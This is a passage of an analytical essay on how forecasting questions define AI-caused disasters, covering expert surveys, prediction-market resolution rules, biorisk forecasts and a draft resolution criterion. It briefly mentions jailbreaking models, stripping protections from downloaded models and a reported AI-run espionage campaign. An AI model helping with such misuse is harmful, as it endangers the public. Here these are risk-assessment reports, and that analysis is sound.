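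The doubling of the median overstates the difference between the two groups' forecasts. People who estimate small probabilities like round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group gives at least 10%. That share was 47% in one group and 51% in the other. The means are a better guide. They differ by 3.2 percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size, but the mean forecast for the narrower event is only about a fifth higher.

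Katja Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) calls the control question "a more specific version of the problem" and accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the wording changes. Grace still thinks the main result is robust, because every version had a median of at least 5%. That is a fair defense of the claim that AI researchers take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from loss of control, because the median for loss of control was higher than the median for the overall risk that includes it.

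Another of the survey's results can't be right if taken literally. Every participant also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%, lower than the 16.2% mean for extinction or severe disempowerment, even though extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome and the five-category question assumes that such an AI will exist. Participants probably gave less to the worst category because they had to split the 100% with four others.

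The format of an answer can have an even larger effect on people without technical training. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave a probability of extinction from AI almost a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". The effect of any causal test would be negligible by comparison.

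AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but hadn't published the results by late March 2026. The creator of Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) then decided to extend the market's deadline and wait for them.

### The same question put to different people

Differences between groups of forecasters can also hide the effect of a test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that adapted the AI Impacts question about AI advances for the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and the organizers had added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded" to the question. But such a small change in wording is unlikely to explain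 a tenfold difference.

AI systems give answers closer to those of the researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% among 241 language models from 33 developers, with 90% of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. If they also think of loss of control when asked about "AI advances", the general question and the control question cover nearly the same event, and excluding assistance would change little. However, the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their 241 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent ones.

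Forecasters disagree widely even when they share a careful definition. In the 2022 tournament, everyone used the same causal clause for extinction, but the median probability by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project by the same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered a broader set of harms from AI over a much longer period, the medians were 40% and 30%, so the ratio between them fell from more than 150 to about 1.3. The longer period may explain this as well as the broader set of harms, since some skeptics expect the same developments later. Still, people who read only the first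 pair of medians would think the two groups agreed on very little.

### What excluding assistance leaves out

The surveys and markets can't isolate the weapon case, so it is better to estimate it directly. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to forecast human-caused epidemics in 2028 that kill more than 100,000 people.

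| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include measures by AI companies against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that the most capable models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections.

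The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Most participants had expected this only after 2030. Because the condition has come true, the 1.5% forecast is a better guide than the baseline, at least for experts who still stand by their answers.

AI's help adds roughly 1.2 percentage points of risk a year (the difference between 1.5% and 0.3%), or about 6% over five years. A question that excludes assistance would leave out most of this risk. With the safeguards, AI's help adds only 0.1 points a year, or about 0.5% over five years.

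Both figures are rough. The 0.3% baseline already includes whatever help from AI the experts expected by 2028, so the chance without any AI is probably lower and AI's contribution somewhat larger. "Human-caused" epidemics also include accidents, and some decision tests might still count one in which a pathogen designed by an AI escaped from a laboratory.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure with a different method, using historical cases and a simple model as well as expert judgment. It considers only attackers who act alone. Suppose AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average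 of about 1.4 million deaths per additional epidemic.

A contribution test might not count these epidemics either. If the probability of an epidemic is 1.5% with AI and 0.3% without it, about one epidemic in five would have happened anyway. That share is low enough for the more-likely-than-not standard but too high for a 5% cut-off, so the tournament's but-for clause could exclude all of them unless investigators learned more about the particular attackers. A strict contribution test can therefore exclude the same events as a decision test, even though most of them depend on AI.

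How much the exclusion matters depends on the size of the disaster in the question. If the 6% chance of AI-assisted epidemics is independent of everything else, adding it to the 71% in Eterevsky's market raises the total only to about 73%, because most of the market's probability comes from much smaller accidents. AI-assisted attacks that kill hundreds of people would add more, but nobody has estimated them in a comparable way. If a question about 100,000 deaths within five years had a probability of 3% when assistance doesn't count, including the epidemics would raise it to almost 9%.

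## Who settles a disputed case, and how to word the question

Even a careful definition of "caused by AI" leaves some events in doubt, so forecasters also have to consider who will rule on them. The judge may be the market's creator, the platform's staff or a panel of experts. Under some criteria, the ruling instead follows what investigators or journalists conclude.

### Creators and platform staff

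A market's creator can rule quickly, and traders can ask about a case in advance. But two creators may treat the same case in opposite ways. Nuño Sempere runs Manifold's *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths of >= 5000*, where traders bet on which company would be most to blame. One trader asked whether Anthropic would be responsible for a meltdown if he replaced a nuclear reactor's control program with Anthropic's coding agent. Sempere thought probably not, but added, "If Claude suggests this to you and you go ahead probably yes." The rules of Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, however, exclude harm that a human does at an agent's suggestion. Damage from faulty code counts if the agent deployed the code by itself, but not if a human approved it.

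Sempere's answers on slow harms are also hard to reconcile. He said that health insurers' use of AI to deny care didn't meet his threshold, perhaps because it wasn't a discrete enough event. But he would accept a rise in suicides that several studies attributed to AI, which isn't a discrete event either.

Traders who disagree with a ruling can rarely overturn it. Under Manifold's guide for moderators, they can correct a blatant mistake but should leave a ruling that is "defensible, even if poorly". If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on an answer, or the market resolves N/A. They would probably struggle to agree on a case where an AI helped to develop a weapon if the creator had never mentioned assistance.

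Platform staff are more likely to treat similar questions alike, but they have less time for each one. Metaculus normally allows 15 minutes, which is enough to read a summary of an accident report but not an agent's logs. Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, also has a staff member decide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, its rival Polymarket relies on a vote by owners of the cryptocurrency UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit UMA to the winners, so each voter tries to guess what the others will choose. This usually favors the correct answer, but it gives voters less guidance when a word has two reasonable meanings.

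In January 2026, Polymarket had a dispute over whether the United States had invaded Venezuela, after American forces bombed the country and captured its president. The criteria defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Nobody doubted that the raid had happened, but the market resolved No because the United States didn't seem to be trying to take territory. People could similarly agree on what happened in an attack but dispute whether an AI "decided" on it.

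Some platforms won't host questions about deaths. After American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Kalshi offered refunds to people who had bet on when he would lose power. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi's chief executive said the site doesn't allow markets directly tied to deaths. A Kalshi question about an AI disaster would presumably have to define the disaster by financial damage.

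### Panels and official findings

Experts can understand technical evidence that a busy moderator could not, and a panel can be small. Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* is a market on whether AI makes pandemic pathogens easier to obtain. Its creator, who works for SecureBio, promised to ask two named people for second opinions if the outcome was ambiguous, and to follow the majority.

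Panels are too expensive for most questions. Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks could be in the top 1% by impact, and it may replace members who are unavailable. A panel also can't fix a vague definition, because experts may agree on every fact and still disagree about what "caused" means.

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* relies on other people's findings. It requires a finding that the use or misuse of a deployed AI system was a primary cause of at least 1,000 deaths in one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents. The finding must appear in an official report or be credibly reported by a major news organization. Humans may share responsibility, but a finding that human error alone caused the deaths doesn't count.

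The AI must also have been directly involved in the "operational chain of events", for example by controlling a vehicle or weapon, or by giving a specific instruction such as "safe to proceed" that people followed. Long-term effects, such as worse mental health from a recommendation system, don't count unless an investigation ties a specific, countable death toll primarily to that system.

These criteria would probably exclude a chatbot that only helped people develop a weapon, since it had no part in the attack. They could include a strike in which an officer followed an AI's recommendation, if investigators named the recommendation as a main cause. The market's criteria are therefore close to a loose decision test, with investigators making the judgment.

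This saves the creator a lot of work, but traders then have to estimate both the chance of a disaster and the chance that someone in authority will blame the AI. Investigators may prefer to blame a person they can discipline, and a government may keep its report secret. A newspaper might overstate the AI's role because that makes a better story, although the criteria require credible reporting of a finding.

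The creator and moderators still judge borderline cases that the reports don't settle. The creator has already ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars can add up over time, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. It is unclear how hundreds of separate crashes form a "clearly linked chain". Only six people had traded when the price was 73%, so the price is weak evidence of how likely such a finding is.

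### What N/A and percentages do to traders

Eterevsky prefers to give a definite answer, but would resolve a year N/A if it had only borderline cases. One trader on Manifold objected that this would take back profits people had already made, which seemed unfair when the outcome was between Yes and No. The trader suggested resolving to a percentage instead. Eterevsky said he could try 50%, but thought finer percentages based on the AI's involvement would be too subjective.

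Suppose two traders each pay 30 mana for 100 Yes shares at 30%. One holds the shares until the market resolves, while the other sells them when the price reaches 60%, for a profit of 30 mana. The table ignores the effect of their trades on the price.

| Resolution | Profit of the trader who holds | Profit of the trader who sold |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70 | 30 |
| No | −30 | 30 |
| N/A | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 |
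| 20% | −10 | 30 |

If a market resolves N/A, the trader who sold loses a profit they would keep under any other resolution. According to Manifold's FAQ, this can push a trader's balance below zero if they have already spent the mana. Manifold now lets only moderators and staff resolve markets N/A and tells creators not to rely on it, so Eterevsky might need a moderator's help to apply his rule. According to a 2024 notice quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Manifold made the change because traders were abusing the system by cashing out profits that an N/A later took back.

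The essay in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* accepts N/A when the criteria provide for it in advance, as Eterevsky's do, but adds that the ambiguity should be no more likely under one outcome than another. Eterevsky's rule doesn't meet that condition, because a quiet year pays the traders who bet on No, while a year with a borderline disaster only returns their mana.

Resolving to a percentage can distort the price even more than resolving N/A. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of a clear case and a 30% chance of only borderline ones, N/A raised the fair price to about 29%. Resolving borderline years to 50% would raise it to 20% + (0.5 × 30%), or 35%. The price equals the 20% chance of a clear case only if borderline years resolve No. This is harsh on someone who bet on Yes and was nearly right, but it is the best choice if the market is meant to estimate a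 probability.

### The evidence for a decision

To apply the decision test, whoever resolves the question needs to reconstruct who chose what. Four kinds of evidence matter most:

- Prompts, which show what people asked for and whether a person or the AI first suggested the plan or target.
- Logs, which show what an agent did between instructions.
- The order of events, which shows whether someone approved a choice before it took effect.
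- Rules and testimony, which show who could refuse and what happened to people who did.

After a plane crash, investigators can usually get much of this from flight recorders and the airline, and they normally publish a report. In a war, the army that carried out the strike holds the records and may not release them, as with the Minab strike.

In cybercrime, the records of what the AI did may be on the criminals' own computers or with the company that runs the model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI did roughly 80–90% of the work autonomously. Anthropic could estimate that share because the group was using its model, Claude. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, only they would have had the conversation logs, and they could have deleted them.

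Late evidence causes a separate problem. In mid-2026, a company filing confirmed that MicroStrategy had sold 32 bitcoins before a Polymarket deadline of May 31. The $175 million market still resolved against traders who had bet on a sale, after Polymarket posted a late clarification of the rules. Cross reports in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that one trader blamed the change for a $500,000 loss.

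The market on AI agents damaging a major company has a similar weakness, because traders must submit all evidence in the comments before the market closes. If an agent destroyed a company's database on December 30, there might be no time to find out whether a human had approved the command. Metaculus can correct a resolution later, but its general policy is not to change tournament prizes it has already announced.

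The contribution test needs less of this evidence in some cases and more in others. A single surviving message may prove that a chatbot solved the group's main technical problem, but proving that the chatbot had no part in the planning would require nearly the whole conversation. Although the test doesn't depend on how long an officer looked at a target, it requires an estimate of what the people would have done without AI, which no log records. A panel would have to examine their skills, equipment and earlier failures, and much of the information about these may be as secret as the prompts.

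Question writers can make the contribution test easier to apply by accepting a weaker standard, such as a credible report that the attackers used AI. This standard requires very little evidence, but the question then covers many attacks in which AI made no difference.

### Questions that have resolved

Two Metaculus questions of this kind have already resolved, both as No. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) covered a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. It resolved in January 2025, with a final forecast of 0.5% from 84 forecasters. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) covered attacks that use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It resolved on December 31, 2024, with a final forecast of 0.4% from 132 forecasters.

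The second question is Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. A copy of its criteria neither defines nor repeats "in some important way", but it is precise about the harm: the attack must kill at least one person, do $10 million in damage, or stop the basic functions of a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million. A trader asked whether phishing emails would count if an LLM wrote more of them than a small team could, but nobody answered in the comments.

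Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* was closer to a decision test. The AI had to be "in charge" of the malware tools and use its own ability to write code and run commands to spread through a chain of three computers. The market resolved No, but it could have resolved Yes on overwhelming evidence of such a chain, even if no one had observed it directly.

The most recent of these questions to resolve was RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which resolved No on July 1, 2026, with a final forecast of 4%. The attack had to use AI substantially, but a credible report calling it "AI-enabled" or "AI-assisted" was sufficient. A two-hour outage of critical infrastructure in a G20 country could count as significant disruption, as could a $1 million loss. However, a government, security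 company or similar authority had to link the attack to a state, and pure espionage didn't count, so the No doesn't mean that attackers weren't using AI.

No large attack in which AI's part was disputed came up under any of these questions. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write thousands of phishing emails. A hospital employee opens one, and the criminals then break into the hospital's network themselves and shut the hospital for two days. The table shows how the AI's role would count under each wording, leaving aside each question's other conditions.

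| Wording | Would the chatbot's role be enough? |
|---|---|
| "Uses LLMs", in the Metaculus criteria | Yes, though the headline's "important way" leaves some doubt |
| "Widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" | Only if most reports described it that way |
| A credible report calls it "AI-assisted" | Yes |
| AI is "in charge" of the malware tools | No |
| An LLM does the majority of the technical work | Probably no |

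The wording in the last row comes from a small Manifold market on large-scale hacking, which had a price of 16% when the copy of the Metaculus question was at 30%. A lower price would be expected, since requiring AI to do most of the work is stricter than requiring that it be used. But only seven people had traded in the small market, and the Metaculus criteria also count attacks that do less financial damage.

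### A draft criterion

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises writers to decide what event counts and to name the document that would prove it. For a disputed AI disaster, there may never be a single document that does this, so the draft below names a panel instead. A finished version would also define "AI" and list the panelists.

Will an AI's decisions lead to at least 100 deaths in one event before 2031?

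1. The event must begin between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2030 and kill at least 100 people within 90 days.
2. An AI must have made most of the plan or design, selected the target, or controlled the equipment involved. The deaths must result from what the AI chose. People may have set the goal.
3. The event doesn't count if people approved the AI's specific choice after a real review. This means that they spent an average of at least ten minutes on each choice, had information that the AI hadn't used, and were free to refuse. If the panel can't establish how they reviewed it, the panel assumes that the review was real.
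4. Helping people develop a weapon isn't enough if they then choose to use it, even if the AI invented the weapon. If the weapon kills people before anyone chooses to use it, rules 2 and 3 apply.
5. Three panelists decide by majority whether the event more likely than not meets these rules. They consider evidence published by June 30, 2032 and rule by December 31, 2032. Without a majority for Yes, the question resolves No.

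In the weapon case, rule 4 covers a chatbot that finds papers and corrects mistakes, so the answer is No. If the chatbot also suggested the target, the panel would turn to rule 3, because rule 4 covers only help with developing the weapon. The answer is still No if the group discussed the suggestion for weeks, looked at other targets and could easily have refused. It could be Yes if they attacked within minutes because the chatbot told them to.

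How the question resolves for the strike depends mostly on the officer's review. If an AI mistook a clinic for a barracks and a published log shows that the officer approved the strike after 20 seconds, the question resolves Yes. If the officer spent half an hour comparing the target with recent satellite images that the AI hadn't used, and could have refused, it resolves No. It also resolves No if the army keeps the log secret and nobody can establish what the officer did.

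That last result is the draft's main weakness, because an army could review targets carelessly without ever causing the question to resolve Yes. The opposite assumption would count nearly every deadly strike on an AI-selected target, since armies rarely publish how long their officers spend on each target. Metaculus warns that a high burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No, but accepts this in some circumstances if there is a clear way to reach either answer. The deadline allows at least 18 months for evidence to emerge after the last possible event, which should be enough for many accident reports but may not be enough for a war.

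### Pairing a narrow question with a broad one

A second question can cover the disasters that the draft leaves out. It would have the same threshold, dates and panel, but an event would count if it met the draft's narrow criterion or if it probably wouldn't have happened without AI. Any event that resolves the narrow question Yes would also resolve the broad one Yes.

| Case | Narrow question | Broad question |
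|---|---|---|
| Weapon that the group couldn't have built without AI | No | Yes |
| Weapon that the group could have built from a manual | No | Probably no |
| Strike on a target nobody else would have picked, approved in 20 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| The same strike, but the length of the review is secret | No | Yes, if the AI's role is known |

The first forecaster in the earlier worked example gave 5% to the order, 8% to the strike and 4% to the crash. If evidence of the officer's careless approval became public, all three would count under the draft, for a total of 17%. The building wouldn't count, because an engineer reviewed it carefully. The broad question would also include the building (1%) and the weapon (6%), for a total of 24%. A reader who saw both forecasts would know that most of the risk came from disasters in which an AI made the important choices. If the approval stayed secret,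 the narrow total would fall to 9% and the broad total would stay at 24%.

The gap between the two forecasts is the chance that a disaster AI only assisted happens and no disaster of the narrower kind does. This can be smaller than the total chance of such an assisted disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a disaster that meets the narrow criterion and, independently, a 40% chance of one that meets only the broad criterion. The broad question's probability is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%, so the gap is 20 percentage points, half the chance of the second kind. Someone who mainly wants to know about weapons should therefore add a separate question about them. The condition from McCaslin and colleagues could provide one.
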